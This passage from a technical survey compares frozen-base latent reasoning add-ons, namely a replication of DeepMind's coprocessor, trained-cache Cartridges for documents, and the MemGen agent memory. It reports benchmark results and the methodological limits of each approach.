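With a frozen GPT-2, both designs did little better on ProsQA than a coin toss. The single network got nearly every puzzle right, so GPT-2 can learn the task when its own weights can change. Access to every layer of the cache, which had helped on general text, made no consistent difference here. It lowered GPT-2's GSM8K score by 4.5 points and raised Qwen's by 1.6, which is close to what chance could produce.

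The original design and the joint variant differ only in whether the base trains, so comparing them gives the most direct estimate of the effect of freezing. On GSM8K, the original design scored 15.0 points lower with GPT-2 and 16.2 points lower with Qwen. The joint variant also trains twice as many weights, but the single network trains no more than the original design and still beat it by 10.0 and 16.1 points. The location of the trained weights therefore seems to have mattered more than their number.

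A likely reason is that a frozen base model has to write the answer with the skills it already has. GPT-2 has very little arithmetic skill, and 12 vectors have limited capacity to supply more. Tire and colleagues found that their smallest Llama model also learned more from fine-tuning than from latents.

The second network helped on GPT-2, where the joint variant solved about 66 more of the 1,319 GSM8K problems than the single network did. On Qwen the two differed by one problem. Coconut, which uses one network, did better than either on GPT-2, but it is slower because it produces its latents one after another. With 16 latents it needs about 17 passes through the model, compared with three for the joint variant.

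Earlier training on general text made the joint variant worse at these tasks. GPT-2 scored 31.5 percent on GSM8K when training started from the ordinary checkpoint, and 26.0 when it started from a system already trained on the web pages. Qwen fell from 38.6 to 35.7 percent on GSM8K and from 99.5 to 88.3 on ProsQA. This weakens the case for the original coprocessor's premise that learning to predict ordinary text would teach it computations useful for reasoning. On Countdown, the group's third reasoning task, the same kind of head start helped, so the conflict may be specifically between general text and the staged procedure.

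### Countdown, with three, four and five numbers

The task in Countdown is to write an arithmetic expression that uses given numbers to reach a target. With 19, 36, 55 and 7 and a target of 65, one solution is 55 + 36 − 7 − 19. The difficulty is easy to control by changing how many numbers are given. There are 192 possible expressions for three numbers, 7,680 for four and 430,080 for five, counting every order, bracketing and choice among the four operations. If latents let a model search through possibilities, extra latents should help most on problems with more numbers.

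Accuracy fell sharply for every system when Coda-Forno's group increased the numbers in each problem from three to five. Adding latents helped slightly up to eight, but going from 8 to 16 lowered accuracy on four-number problems. The single network's accuracy stayed very close to that of the systems with two networks.

GSM8K accuracy was also roughly flat as the number of latents grew. The group tried the joint Qwen system, without staged training, on two more sets of word problems, and the results were no better. Accuracy on SVAMP peaked at about 45 percent with four latents and then settled near 42. On MultiArith it dropped from about 28 percent with two latents to under 20 with sixteen. Yet perplexity on general text, a measure of how well the model predicts the next word, improved with every increase in latents.

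### Do the latents specialise?

Sixteen latents can do more than one only if they carry different information. To test this in the joint variant, Coda-Forno's group recorded the vectors that the coprocessor produced for each latent over many inputs. For latent i, they found the smallest set of directions that covers 97 percent of the variation in its vectors. They then measured how much of the variation in another latent, j, lies along the same directions:

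overlap = variation of latent j along latent i's directions / total variation of latent j

The overlap is 0 if one latent varies only from east to west and the other only from north to south, and 1 if both vary only from east to west.

After training on general text, the average overlap was 0.987. In GPT-2, about two directions out of 768 covered a latent's variation, so unrelated latents would have had an overlap of roughly 0.003. All sixteen latents were therefore varying along nearly the same two directions. Task training reduced the overlap slightly, to 0.938 on Countdown and 0.914 on GSM8K. Without the staged procedure, the overlap on GSM8K was 0.962 and accuracy was 11.2 percent, compared with 31.5 percent with it.

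High overlap alone doesn't prove that the latents are redundant, because two latents could hold different intermediate results in the same space. Word embeddings also share one space, whatever the words' positions in a sentence, and that doesn't make the words redundant. The case for redundancy is convincing mainly because the accuracy results agree with it. If the additional latents had carried new and useful information, adding them should have improved accuracy.

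The problem also does not come from splitting the work between two networks. *SIM-CoT* (2025) describes it in Coconut, where accuracy dropped sharply after the fifth latent and a failed model's latents had become nearly alike in content. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same convergence in models that reason about images. Those models could use latents computed for them from the right information but struggled to produce such latents themselves.

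### Forcing the latents apart

In a later version of their paper, Coda-Forno's group added a penalty for latents that point in similar directions:

loss = prediction loss + λ × average of cos²(angle between two latents)

A pair of latents contributes 1 to the average if they point in the same direction, 0.25 if they are 60 degrees apart, and 0 if they are at right angles. The coefficient λ sets the penalty's weight.

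Setting λ to 3 with 16 latents raised accuracy on 1,024 four-number Countdown problems from 51.1 to 62.6 percent. With this regularisation, accuracy also kept rising as the group added latents. The regularised system learned more slowly at first but kept improving after the ordinary one had levelled off. Average overlap fell substantially, to 0.55, though Coda-Forno's group somewhat overstate the result when they call the subspaces non-overlapping.

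The penalty had no systematic effect on GSM8K accuracy, which stayed around 30 percent at every strength. On general text, perplexity got worse as λ increased. The group suggest that a model predicting ordinary text tends to use its latents redundantly to support confident predictions. Redundancy could help through attention, because sixteen entries with the same key and value act like one entry whose e^score is sixteen times as large. Copies of a useful hint therefore take a larger share of attention than one copy would. If redundancy does help in this way, Google DeepMind's objective rewards the same redundancy that hurts on Countdown.

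It is less clear what the separated latents contain. A coprocessor can satisfy the penalty partly by adding a different constant to each latent, which would help the base tell them apart without giving it new information. *DLWM* (2026), on a system that answers questions about images through several parallel latent "worlds", warns that orthogonality does not guarantee that latents differ in meaning. With the system's penalty, all the worlds still gave the same answer to 54.2 percent of questions, compared with 71.6 percent without it.

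For GSM8K, Coda-Forno's group think the staged procedure already arranges the latents in blocks, one for each written step, and that pushing apart latents within a block works against this. They propose encouraging differences only between steps, which may work better. *ProLaViT* (2026) does roughly that for reasoning about images. It compares the average vector of each step, tolerates similarity up to a learned threshold, and penalises similarity more when the steps are far apart.

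### How comparable is the replication?

The models were much smaller than Gemma-2 2B, which probably matters most for the frozen designs. A coprocessor can do little with a base model that can barely do arithmetic, so a stronger frozen base might well have narrowed the gap on GSM8K. The replication can't show how large the gap would be at 2 billion parameters or in a current model.

The smaller amount of text is a more serious concern for Qwen than for GPT-2. Liu and colleagues at Google DeepMind used about 80 tokens per coprocessor weight, while the GPT-2 runs used over 300 and the Qwen runs about 13. Liu's group found that GSM8K accuracy kept rising with longer training, so training of the Qwen coprocessor may have stopped too early. They also got their largest gains with 64 latents, four times as many as Coda-Forno's group used on general text.

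The GPT-2 coprocessor started from random weights, at least in the comparison with the 254-million-parameter network. Starting from random weights reduced the gain of Google DeepMind's coprocessor on GSM8K by about a fifth. The three-pass schedule is a less likely explanation than the others, because it should affect running time but not scores, provided that the single pass computes the same latents.

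The GSM8K scores in the two studies also measure different things. Google DeepMind tested a coprocessor with no training for the task, whereas Coda-Forno's group trained every system on it, which favours any system whose base can learn. But the parameter counts favour the systems with two networks, which have twice as many weights as the single network and should have won easily if the coprocessor were an efficient way to use them.

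### The price of a base that stays frozen

The joint variant, the single network and continued pretraining all change the base's weights, so they lose the property that made the coprocessor attractive as a module. If an operator removes the coprocessor from the joint variant, the remaining base is one that was trained alongside it, and someone would have to test that model again. An operator who also keeps the old base has to store two models.

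Training the base has drawbacks that GSM8K scores don't measure. Coda-Forno's group trained on sequences of 512 tokens and tested on up to 1,024, which the original GPT-2 supports. The cache variant held up well to one and a half times the training length and deteriorated slightly at twice the length. The joint GPT-2 system deteriorated rapidly once the text exceeded the training length. The group attribute this to the way GPT-2 encodes positions, but the frozen GPT-2 encodes them the same way, so updating the weights must have played a part.

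The damage can be far worse. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) compared CoLaR, a model trained to reason in latents on grade-school mathematics, with the 1-billion-parameter Llama model it started from. CoLaR scored 25.44 percent on MMLU, down from 46.07 and close to the 25 percent expected from random guessing. A method that kept part of the reasoning in ordinary words lost only 3.81 points, so forgetting on this scale is avoidable, but freezing the base model avoids it without any special care.

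Coda-Forno's controls do not include a frozen base with 16 fixed soft tokens, a comparison that matters for modularity. The tokens would be as easy to remove as the coprocessor and thousands of times smaller. Without this control, the study can show that freezing the base reduced performance in these models, but not whether a coprocessor is the best module to attach to a frozen base.

How much performance is lost by freezing the base also depends on the module's design and training. The encoder of Tire and colleagues, which improved all four of their frozen models, writes its latents in blocks, computing each block from the frozen model's state after the previous ones. It was trained on written solution steps rather than web pages. Even fixed soft tokens can work well when the base is capable enough. In *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026)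 used them to recover at least 90 percent of the gains from reinforcement learning in 22 of 23 settings, with the base frozen throughout.

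## Cartridges: a trained cache that stands in for a document

A Cartridge is a small trained cache that gives a frozen model the contents of a document or collection. A developer trains it once, saves it, and loads it in place of the text whenever a user asks about that material. Eyuboglu and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, designed Cartridges for material that people query repeatedly, such as medical records, company filings and codebases. Unlike a coprocessor, a Cartridge doesn't require the operator to run a second network.

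### Trained entries in place of a text

A Cartridge holds p trained keys and values at every layer. The developer chooses p, which ranged from 128 to 8,192 in the main experiments. The method is prefix tuning applied to a document instead of a task. Eyuboglu's group could train the entries without the extra network that Li and Liang needed because they started from a cache that the model had computed from real text. On LongHealth, a set of multiple-choice questions about fictional patients' records, Cartridges scored 29.9 percent when they started from random numbers, 51.3 percent when they started from the cache of an unrelated text, and 55.3 percent when they started from the cache of the records' first p tokens.

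Training leaves one cache entry fixed, the one for the token that opens every text. This entry is an attention sink, meaning that many heads give it a large share of their attention whatever the text is about. When Eyuboglu's group trained this entry too, accuracy on unrelated questions sometimes dropped below 30 percent before recovering.

A Cartridge saves working memory on the server, but it is still much larger than the text. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) gives figures for Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, that work out to just under 150 MB of cache per thousand tokens. At that rate, a patient record of 11,700 tokens needs about 1.7 GB as an ordinary cache and about 86 MB as a Cartridge of 585 entries. The plain text would take up roughly 50 KB.

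### Why memorising the text is not enough

The obvious way to train a Cartridge is to have the model predict each next word of the document. Eyuboglu's group tried this on a company's annual report. The model could then reproduce the text almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the full cache. But it did badly on questions that required reasoning or combining different parts of the report. The entries had been trained only to help the model continue the report, but they influence everything it writes afterwards.

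Self-study, the procedure developed instead, trains the Cartridge on conversations about the document. The model receives a chunk of 512 to 4,096 tokens from the document and one of five general kinds of instruction, such as to ask for a summary or to think of a practical use for the information. It then writes a question, and a second copy, which receives the chunk and the question but not the instruction, writes the answer. The model needs only one chunk at a time, so the document can be longer than its context window.

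The developer then runs the model over each conversation twice, once with the chunk in context (the teacher) and once with the Cartridge instead (the student). Training adjusts the Cartridge until the student's probabilities for each next token are close to the teacher's:

loss = sum over all (x, c) and all positions i of KL( P(next token | c, x before i) ‖ P_Z(next token | x before i) )

Here c is the chunk, x is the conversation, and P_Z gives the probabilities of the same frozen model with the Cartridge Z loaded. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another:

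KL(P ‖ Q) = sum over tokens t of P(t) × ln(P(t) / Q(t))

Suppose the teacher gives "March" a probability of 0.7 and "April" 0.3, while the student gives each 0.5. The divergence is 0.7 × ln 1.4 + 0.3 × ln 0.6, or about 0.08, and it falls to zero when the two agree. Next-token training on the same conversation would use only the word the model wrote, while distillation also teaches the student how plausible the alternative was.

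Eyuboglu's group tested the two objectives on identical conversations. Compared with the simpler objective, distillation raised accuracy on LongHealth from 47.6 to 51.3 percent and the chrF score on a translation task from 24.9 to about 33. chrF measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a reference. Using five kinds of instruction instead of one helped by a similar amount on both tasks, but made no difference on questions about research papers. Distillation's advantage is partly efficiency, since quality was still rising with more training and the simpler objective might eventually have caught up.

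### How well a Cartridge replaces reading

Averaged over the benchmarks, Cartridges matched the quality of reading the text while using 38.6 times less memory, and peak throughput, in tokens per second, was 26.4 times higher. The memory saving depended heavily on the material, reaching 10 times on LongHealth and 100 times on the research papers. Methods that shorten the prompt or drop entries from an ordinary cache lost quality even at twofold compression.

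The translation task used a 484,000-token textbook on Kalamang, a language with very little written material. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model can read 128,000 tokens at once. With a Cartridge trained on the whole book, it scored 11.0 chrF points higher than when it read roughly the first quarter. Its score with the Cartridge also matched its score when it read a 60,000-token version of the book, edited by hand to remove irrelevant parts.

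Matching the accuracy of a model that reads the full text is a weaker result than it sounds, because small models read very long texts badly. The LongHealth test joined ten patients' records into one document of more than 100,000 tokens. When Hardalov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B only the relevant record, it answered 87.4 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 65.5 percent when it read all ten. A Cartridge of the relevant record, ten times smaller than its ordinary cache, gave 80.1 percent, which is better than reading all ten records but worse than reading the relevant one. Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, followed the original recipe on single records with Llama 3.1 8B and got worse results. At the main size tested, Cartridges scored 23 to 29.5 points below reading the record. At the best size they were still 11.4 points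 below, and that size saved almost no memory.

The loss of accuracy also depends on the type of document. In Hardalov's experiments, accuracy on technical support notes did not fall with Cartridges 100 times smaller than the ordinary cache. On financial reports full of tables, it fell from 66.8 percent with the text itself to 62.7 percent with a Cartridge half the size of the ordinary cache, and to 23.0 percent with one 100 times smaller.

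The main drawback of a Cartridge is the computation needed to train it. Eyuboglu's group took about 30 minutes on eight H100 processors to train a good one for the 8-billion-parameter Llama, whereas the model can read the text in a single pass. Training is worthwhile only if users ask enough questions before the document changes.

Eyuboglu's group also stored the same documents in LoRA matrices of equal size. The best LongHealth score was 55.6 percent for a Cartridge and 47.25 for LoRA. On MMLU, which is unrelated to the documents, accuracy with LoRA dropped to 45.3 percent as the matrices grew, while accuracy with a Cartridge went only from 54.7 to 54.3. The Cartridge figures compare large Cartridges with small ones, so they don't show how much accuracy the model loses when any Cartridge is added. An appendix gives 60.0 percent as the starting point for LoRA and describes the Cartridge's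 degradation as mostly independent of size. If 60.0 is close to the unmodified model's score, even the smallest Cartridge lowered accuracy by about five points.

### Loading several Cartridges together

Eyuboglu's group trained separate Cartridges on the annual reports of AMD, Pepsi, American Express and Boeing, then concatenated them in pairs without further training. On questions that required information from both reports, the model predicted the correct answers better with both Cartridges than with only one, or with the text of the two reports truncated to fit its context window. These are weak baselines because each left out some of the material the model needed, but the result does show that two independently trained Cartridges can be used together.

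Hardalov's group at Amazon state that nobody had explicitly tested such combinations, overlooking the experiment with pairs. But their own experiment was much larger, using one Cartridge for each of LongHealth's 20 patients. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| How the Cartridges were trained | Only the relevant one loaded | All 20 loaded |
|---|---|---|
| Each one separately | 73.6 | 26.0 |
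| Together, 10 active at a time | 78.9 | 56.4 |
| Together, all 20 active | 79.0 | 77.8 |

The model scored 37.5 percent without any record, so loading 20 separately trained Cartridges was worse than loading none, even though the right one was among them.

To fix this, a quarter of the training examples included other patients' Cartridges as distractors, while the teacher was still given only the relevant text. This trained the Cartridges not to interfere with answers to questions about other patients. Shuffling their order afterwards did not change accuracy.

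Shepard's experiments cover the range between two and 20 Cartridges. With two loaded, accuracy was 3.75 points lower than with the relevant one alone, a difference that could be chance. It was 16.9 points lower with four and 26.3 points lower with eight. Each Cartridge contained its own copy of the start marker, and removing all but the first copy recovered 13.75 points with eight loaded, about half of the loss. The attention formula suggests why the copies do harm. If one marker takes half of a head's attention, eight identical markers take eight ninths, leaving one ninth for everything else. Hardalov's group left all special tokens in place, so the extra copies may also explain part of the collapse they saw, although they used a different model.

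Shepard also tried a form of joint training, but it gave no measurable protection. This doesn't contradict Hardalov's result, because Shepard mixed conversations about other records into each Cartridge's training data. Hardalov's group loaded the other Cartridges themselves during training, which is much closer to how the model is used later.

Joint training makes the modules less independent. Hardalov's Cartridges are separate files, but each was trained to work alongside the others in its collection. No one has yet shown that a developer could later train a Cartridge for a new document and add it without retraining the rest.

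Loading every document's Cartridge is impractical in a large collection, so Hardalov's group used an ordinary search system to pick the relevant documents and loaded only the Cartridges for those. On LongHealth, this matched the best result from retrieving text (75.4 percent) with 2,673 tokens in the cache instead of 9,860. Retrieved text did slightly better on technical support notes, probably because the answers depend on exact wording.

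Besides allowing documents to be replaced individually, using one Cartridge per document was more accurate than using one for the whole collection. On LongHealth, separate Cartridges scored 80.1 percent and a single Cartridge at most 72.6 percent. On the financial reports, the scores were 45.0 percent and at most 14.1 percent, respectively.

### Questions that have nothing to do with the document

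In *Cartridges++*, Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when users ask about something other than the loaded document. They loaded Cartridges into small Qwen and Gemma models and measured general knowledge, instruction following, and how often an answer falsely cited or quoted the document.

Cartridges did worse on all three than ordinary caches with entries dropped. They also disturbed the model more than the uncompressed document did. In a separate test, models with a Cartridge often answered questions about the document as though it contained evidence that wasn't there. That is a serious fault in a medical or legal assistant, because the user can't see the supposed source in the cache.

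Laguna and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective. A reusable memory should meet two requirements:

- On questions about the document, the model should behave as if it had read the text.
- On all other questions, it should behave as if nothing were loaded.

Self-study generates only conversations about the document, so training never penalises the cache entries for attracting attention when they are irrelevant. An ordinary cache has less of this problem because its keys come from the model's pretrained weights, which already produce low attention scores for unrelated material.

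The collapse with 20 patients looks like the same fault. A question about one patient is off-topic for the other 19 Cartridges, and separate training didn't teach them to leave the answer unaffected.

Laguna's group propose two remedies. The first mixes general-purpose conversations into the training data and uses the frozen model without a Cartridge as the teacher. Even a 1 percent share helped substantially. They settled on 5 percent because much larger shares made answers about the document worse. This remedy adds no overhead when the model is in use.

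The second remedy leaves the Cartridge unchanged and adds a router, a small program that decides whether to load the Cartridge for each question. The router compares the question with questions from self-study and averages its similarity to the ten closest. If the average is below a threshold, the model answers without the Cartridge. On three sets of documents, the router accepted over 90 percent of relevant questions and rejected over 90 percent of unrelated ones. The model answers rejected questions exactly as the base model would, which mixed training can only approximate. But if the router wrongly rejects a question, the model has to answer without the document, so operators need to test the router too.

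### Where the content sits

Editing a Cartridge requires knowing which of its numbers hold the information. In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) compared how keys and values changed during training. The keys hardly changed direction, while the values often changed about ten times as much. Diaz concludes that keys act as stable routers, which determine when an entry receives attention, and that values carry most of the compressed content.

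To test this, Diaz trained one Cartridge on LongHealth and another on different material, then replaced the first Cartridge's keys with the second's. The number of correct answers out of 200 fell from 76 to 68 for the larger Llama model, from 60 to 57 for the smaller one, and from 71 to 57 for a Qwen model. Diaz considers the loss mild and says the keys can be shared.

The swap changed more answers than the totals suggest. The larger Llama model originally got 76 questions right. After the swap, it got only 34 of those right, along with 34 others it had previously missed. That overlap is more than chance would produce, but it is less than half of the original correct answers. The scores were also low before the swap, because these Cartridges had received only a fraction of the usual training. Both Cartridges had started from the cache of the same Wikipedia article. Keys that start out identical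 and barely change in training will remain similar, so the experiment doesn't show that keys with different starting points are interchangeable.

The finding narrows the search for what to edit from the whole Cartridge to its values, but Diaz did not try to link particular values to particular facts.

### Deleting a document and correcting a fact

If a document has its own Cartridge, the operator can delete the whole document simply by removing the Cartridge file and clearing any conversations that used it. A thorough deletion would also have to include the self-study conversations, which repeat the document's contents in plain text. Joint training could in principle leak one patient's details into another patient's Cartridge, but Hardalov's results suggest that it doesn't leak them to any useful degree. When the relevant Cartridge was missing, accuracy fell to between 27 and 31 percent,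 below the model's 37.5 percent with nothing loaded.

Replacing a document means training again. Shepard tried to reduce the training needed by continuing to train one Cartridge as 13 more patient records arrived one at a time. The table shows accuracy on questions about all 14 records after the last update, and how much training that update took relative to training a new Cartridge on all of them.

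| Method | Accuracy, percent | Cost of the last update |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 35.0 | – |
| Trained on new records only | 37.5 | About 1/15 |
| Half of the old conversations mixed in | 51.8 | About half |
| All old conversations mixed in | 52.5 | About 6 percent more |
| New Cartridge trained on everything | 46.4 | 1 |

The low-compute update was useless because each round of training damaged what the Cartridge already held. The last three rows differ too little for this test to distinguish them, so the practical saving was about half.

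These updates added records and left the old facts unchanged. None of the studies discussed here tested finding and changing a single fact inside a trained Cartridge. An editor can search a text for a wrong dosage and overwrite it, but no entry in a Cartridge corresponds to a sentence, and training adjusted all the entries together on questions about every part of the document. Hardalov and colleagues warn that sensitive information in a Cartridge may be difficult to audit or redact.

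The closest test, in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), used facts that had changed on Wikipedia. It compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B from one monthly snapshot to the next, including training a new Cartridge on each month's changed articles. The Cartridges largely preserved unchanged facts, but on changed facts they scored on average 0.8 points below the model without any update. This is weak evidence about editing, because each month had about 528 articles and Hardalov's group found that a single Cartridge for hundreds of documents works badly even when nothing has changed.

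Experiments on ordinary caches suggest that local edits to a Cartridge would be hard. In an ordinary cache, an editor at least knows which entries came from which words. Yet when a program recomputes only the entries for a changed field, the model still gives the old answer, according to *Models Take Notes at Prefill* (2026), because later entries already contain conclusions drawn from the old value. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) reports that correcting outdated answers can also damage answers that were complete before. Some repairs do work in ordinary caches. *Contiguity, Not Importance* (2026), for example, studies which later entries to recompute from the edited text when there isn't time to redo them all. This isn't possible with a Cartridge, because its entries come from training and the model can't recompute them from a corrected sentence.

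Editing the self-study conversations used for training would be more promising. They are text, so a developer could search them for the outdated fact, regenerate the ones that mention it, and continue training. Mixing in old conversations that still contain the fact would teach it to the Cartridge again. Nobody seems to have measured how completely such retraining removes a fact, or what else it changes.

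The alternative is to leave the Cartridge unchanged and supply a correction next to it. Shepard tested this mostly with outdated text and ordinary caches. On questions that required combining two facts, the model used a single realistic correction only about a third of the time. When the correction repeated the question it was meant to answer, the model used it over 90 percent of the time. Corrections in this form also worked with trained Cartridges. But the model adopted a false value presented in the same way 87.7 percent of the time, so whoever writes the corrections can control the answers. The old value also stays in the Cartridge, and the model can return to it whenever someone loads the Cartridge without the correction.

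## MemGen: an add-on that writes memories into a frozen agent

*MemGen* (Zhang, Fu and Yan, 2025) stores what an agent learns from training tasks so that it does better on similar ones later, whereas a Cartridge stores documents that a developer chose in advance. An agent here is a language model that works in several steps, for example by searching the web, reading the results and searching again. MemGen keeps the agent's base model frozen and puts everything the agent learns into two small add-ons, a trigger and a weaver. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) calls this kind of memory latent, because it sits in a model's internal vectors rather than in readable text.

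### How a memory enters the answer

The base model writes its answer token by token. At each comma, full stop or similar delimiter, the trigger uses the model's hidden states, which are its internal vectors for the text so far, to compute the probability of inserting a memory. The system then decides by a random draw with that probability. Usually the model carries on writing without a memory. Otherwise, it pauses while the weaver turns the same hidden states into a fixed number of latents (two, four or eight), then continues with the latents in its context.

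The trigger and the weaver are both LoRA adapters for the base model. The same network runs with the trigger adapter to make the decision, with the weaver adapter to write latents, and with neither to write text. Both adapters have rank 16 and change only the query and value matrices. For Qwen3-8B, the largest model in the experiments, each adapter has about 7.7 million trained parameters, not counting any small output layers. This is roughly a thousandth of the model's size. By comparison, Google DeepMind's coprocessor has as many weights as its base model.

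Each latent has the same width as a word embedding. Zhang and colleagues say the latents are prepended to the hidden states, but in their examples the latents appear between sentences, where the trigger fired. They can therefore influence only what comes after them.

### Learning from solutions and from rewards

The weaver trains first, with latents inserted at every delimiter or at a random selection of them. The supervised version has the same objective as the coprocessor, but the text to predict comes from recorded solutions to tasks. The other version uses GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which the agent makes several attempts at each task and receives a reward R for each:

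advantage of an attempt = its reward − average reward of the group

objective = max E[advantage × log p(attempt | task, latents)]

The full formula also penalises drift from a reference model, but the experiments set that penalty to zero. If one of four attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average reward is 0.25, so the successful attempt has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. Training makes the tokens of the successful attempt more likely and those of the failures less likely. Both versions update only the weaver.

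Next-token prediction provides a target at every token, but it teaches the agent to imitate the recorded solution, including its wording. A reward for the outcome doesn't specify how to reach it, so the weaver can learn to support solutions that nobody demonstrated. But this reward provides no signal when all attempts score the same, and it reinforces attempts that exploit a flaw in the scoring just as it reinforces good ones.

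The trigger trains second, with the weaver fixed. No one can label the right moments for a memory, so this step always uses rewards:

max E[R − λ × sum over decisions of max(0, d − p̄)]

Here d is 1 for calling the weaver and 0 for skipping it, λ sets the weight of the penalty, and p̄ is the average rate of calls in attempts with at least the median reward. If p̄ is 0.3, each call adds a penalty of 0.7 × λ and skipping adds none. When those attempts call the weaver more often, p̄ rises and the penalty per call falls.

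### Comparisons with fine-tuning and other kinds of memory

Zhang and colleagues compared MemGen with twelve other methods, using three models and eight main benchmarks. One of its two versions came first every time. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3-8B, in percent. ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text simulation, TriviaQA contains questions that the agent answers with a search engine, and KodCode contains programming problems. ExpeL stores lessons from past attempts as text and retrieves them.

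| Method | ALFWorld | TriviaQA | KodCode | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base alone | 58.93 | 52.18 | 49.10 | 89.48 |
| ExpeL | 78.97 | 65.54 | 57.20 | 86.20 |
| Coprocessor | 73.28 | 61.42 | 64.90 | 76.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 83.59 | 74.55 | 64.75 | 90.76 |
| MemGen, supervised | 85.82 | 77.22 | 66.15 | 91.25 |
| Fine-tuning with GRPO | 85.60 | 76.15 | 73.35 | 92.30 |
| MemGen, GRPO | 90.60 | 80.65 | 76.16 | 93.20 |

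The fairest comparison is with fine-tuning on the same signal, where MemGen leads by about half a point to five points, much less than its lead over the base model alone. On KodCode, switching from recorded solutions to rewards added 8.6 points to ordinary fine-tuning, and MemGen added another 2.8. A module this small keeping up with fine-tuning is still notable, given how badly frozen base models did in Coda-Forno's replication of the coprocessor. It probably helps that Qwen3-8B is far more capable than the models in that study.

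Some of MemGen's gains over the base model have little to do with memory. SmolLM3-3B, another of the three models, scored 16.22 percent on MATH. Asking it to reason step by step raised this to 56.33 percent, and supervised MemGen reached only 57.44. In a transfer test with the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weaver trained on programming raised the MATH score from 36.6 to 54.2 percent, while one trained on MATH itself reached 47.12. Programming experience contains few facts about competition mathematics, so the latents probably changed how the model goes about answering.

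The timing of the latents matters too. On KodCode, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 55.83 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 56.20 with latents at every delimiter and 58.16 with the trained trigger. Latents at random positions lowered the score to between 52.95 and 54.55. Training all of the weaver's weights instead of a LoRA adapter added about two points on KodCode and TriviaQA and three on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

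*ElasticMem* (2026) reports lower scores for MemGen, even with a larger model. Using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, MemGen averaged 39 percent on familiar ALFWorld settings and 34 percent on new ones over five training runs. Zhang and colleagues reported 40.3 percent for the supervised version and 54.3 percent for the GRPO version, using the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The set-ups may differ, and *ElasticMem* proposes a competing method, but the gap is large enough that the original figures need an independent check.

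### A frozen base can still belong to an agent that forgets

Fine-tuning a model on one task after another tends to erase earlier skills, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Zhang and colleagues argue that MemGen reduces this forgetting because the base model's weights never change. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on algebra questions, GPQA, GSM8K and KodCode, in sequence. After the last stage, the fine-tuned model had fallen to 24.14 percent on GSM8K, while the model with MemGen scored 53.72 percent, down from 55.67 percent one stage earlier.

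In *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) got a very different result with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They trained MemGen on three domains in three different orders. The table tracks accuracy on the first domain in each order.

| Order of training | Base alone | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, code | 30.4 | 58.2 | 33.4 | 32.0 |
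| Code, science, mathematics | 72.0 | 73.2 | 6.8 | 29.6 |
| Science, code, mathematics | 88.2 | 90.0 | 87.4 | 84.4 |

In the first order, MemGen had lost nearly everything it had learned about mathematics after the next stage. In the second, training on science left the agent almost unable to solve programming problems, although its frozen base alone could still solve 72 percent of them. The base's weights are frozen, but each stage changes the weaver's weights and can overwrite what they stored. The weaver then keeps inserting latents that disturb the base. It is unclear why the original test showed so little of this, since both the models and the data differed.

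Yu and colleagues propose MoLEM, which gives each domain its own modules. Each stage trains a set of four experts, which are weavers built as LoRA adapters, and a router that picks two of them and takes a weighted average of their latents. Before the next stage, the developer freezes this set and adds a new one. Each domain also has a small autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct the base's last hidden state for prompts from that domain. For a new prompt, the system uses the set for the domain whose autoencoder has the lowest reconstruction error. If every autoencoder's error is above its threshold, the base answers without latents.

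After all three stages, MoLEM averaged 73.93 percent, compared with 63.53 for the base and 63.47 for MemGen. Nearly all of the gain over the base came from mathematics. Keeping the domains separate mattered much more than having several experts. A separate expert for each domain averaged 70.20, compared with 51.80 for four experts shared by all domains.

MoLEM forgot nothing in these tests, largely because later training can't change the older experts. It depends on choosing the right set of experts, which was easy here because mathematics, multiple-choice science and programming prompts look very different from one another. The autoencoders sent between 91.6 and 98 percent of test prompts to the correct domain and none to a wrong one. A physics problem that needs a short program would be a harder test. Each new domain also adds more modules.

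### Planning, procedural and working memory?

Zhang and colleagues also claim that MemGen develops distinct, human-like memory functions without being trained to. They averaged the vectors in each group of latents to get one vector per memory, then sorted these into four clusters with K-means, which assigns each point to the nearest of a chosen number of centres. They then ran the agent on TriviaQA, discarding memories close to one cluster at a time, and human annotators assigned each failed attempt to one of eight types of failure.

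Removing cluster 2 led to more failures of planning and of combining information, so the researchers call that cluster planning memory. Removing cluster 3 led to more errors with tools and answer formats, so they call cluster 3 procedural memory. Removing cluster 1 led to more misunderstandings of the task and more actions that contradicted the agent's own reasoning. They call clusters 1 and 4 working memory, although removing cluster 1 also harmed planning.

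This is decent evidence that the latents affect behaviour and that different latents affect it differently. The evidence that they serve separate memory functions is much weaker. K-means returns four clusters whenever it is set to find four, whether or not the data contain them. Zhang and colleagues also used a loose rule for removing memories. They discarded a memory if the cluster's centre was among the ten vectors nearest to it, out of the four centres and the model's whole vocabulary, so one memory could count as belonging to several clusters. They report no control in which they removed the same number of memories at random. Because each failed attempt got only one label, an increase in one type of failure can hide another.

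A cluster could correspond to just a stage of the task. Latents that usually come just before a search call would look like procedural memory if removing them caused malformed searches, even if they stored no knowledge about searching. A better test would swap latents between tasks at the same stage and check whether task-specific information moves with them. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) describes tests of this kind on models that reason about images. Swapping latents transferred little information between examples, and most of the gain remained when the model kept only the markers around the latents. But Tire and colleagues found that latents from the wrong question clearly hurt performance in their system, so MemGen's latents might or might not carry task-specific information.

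### Memory that keeps changing after training

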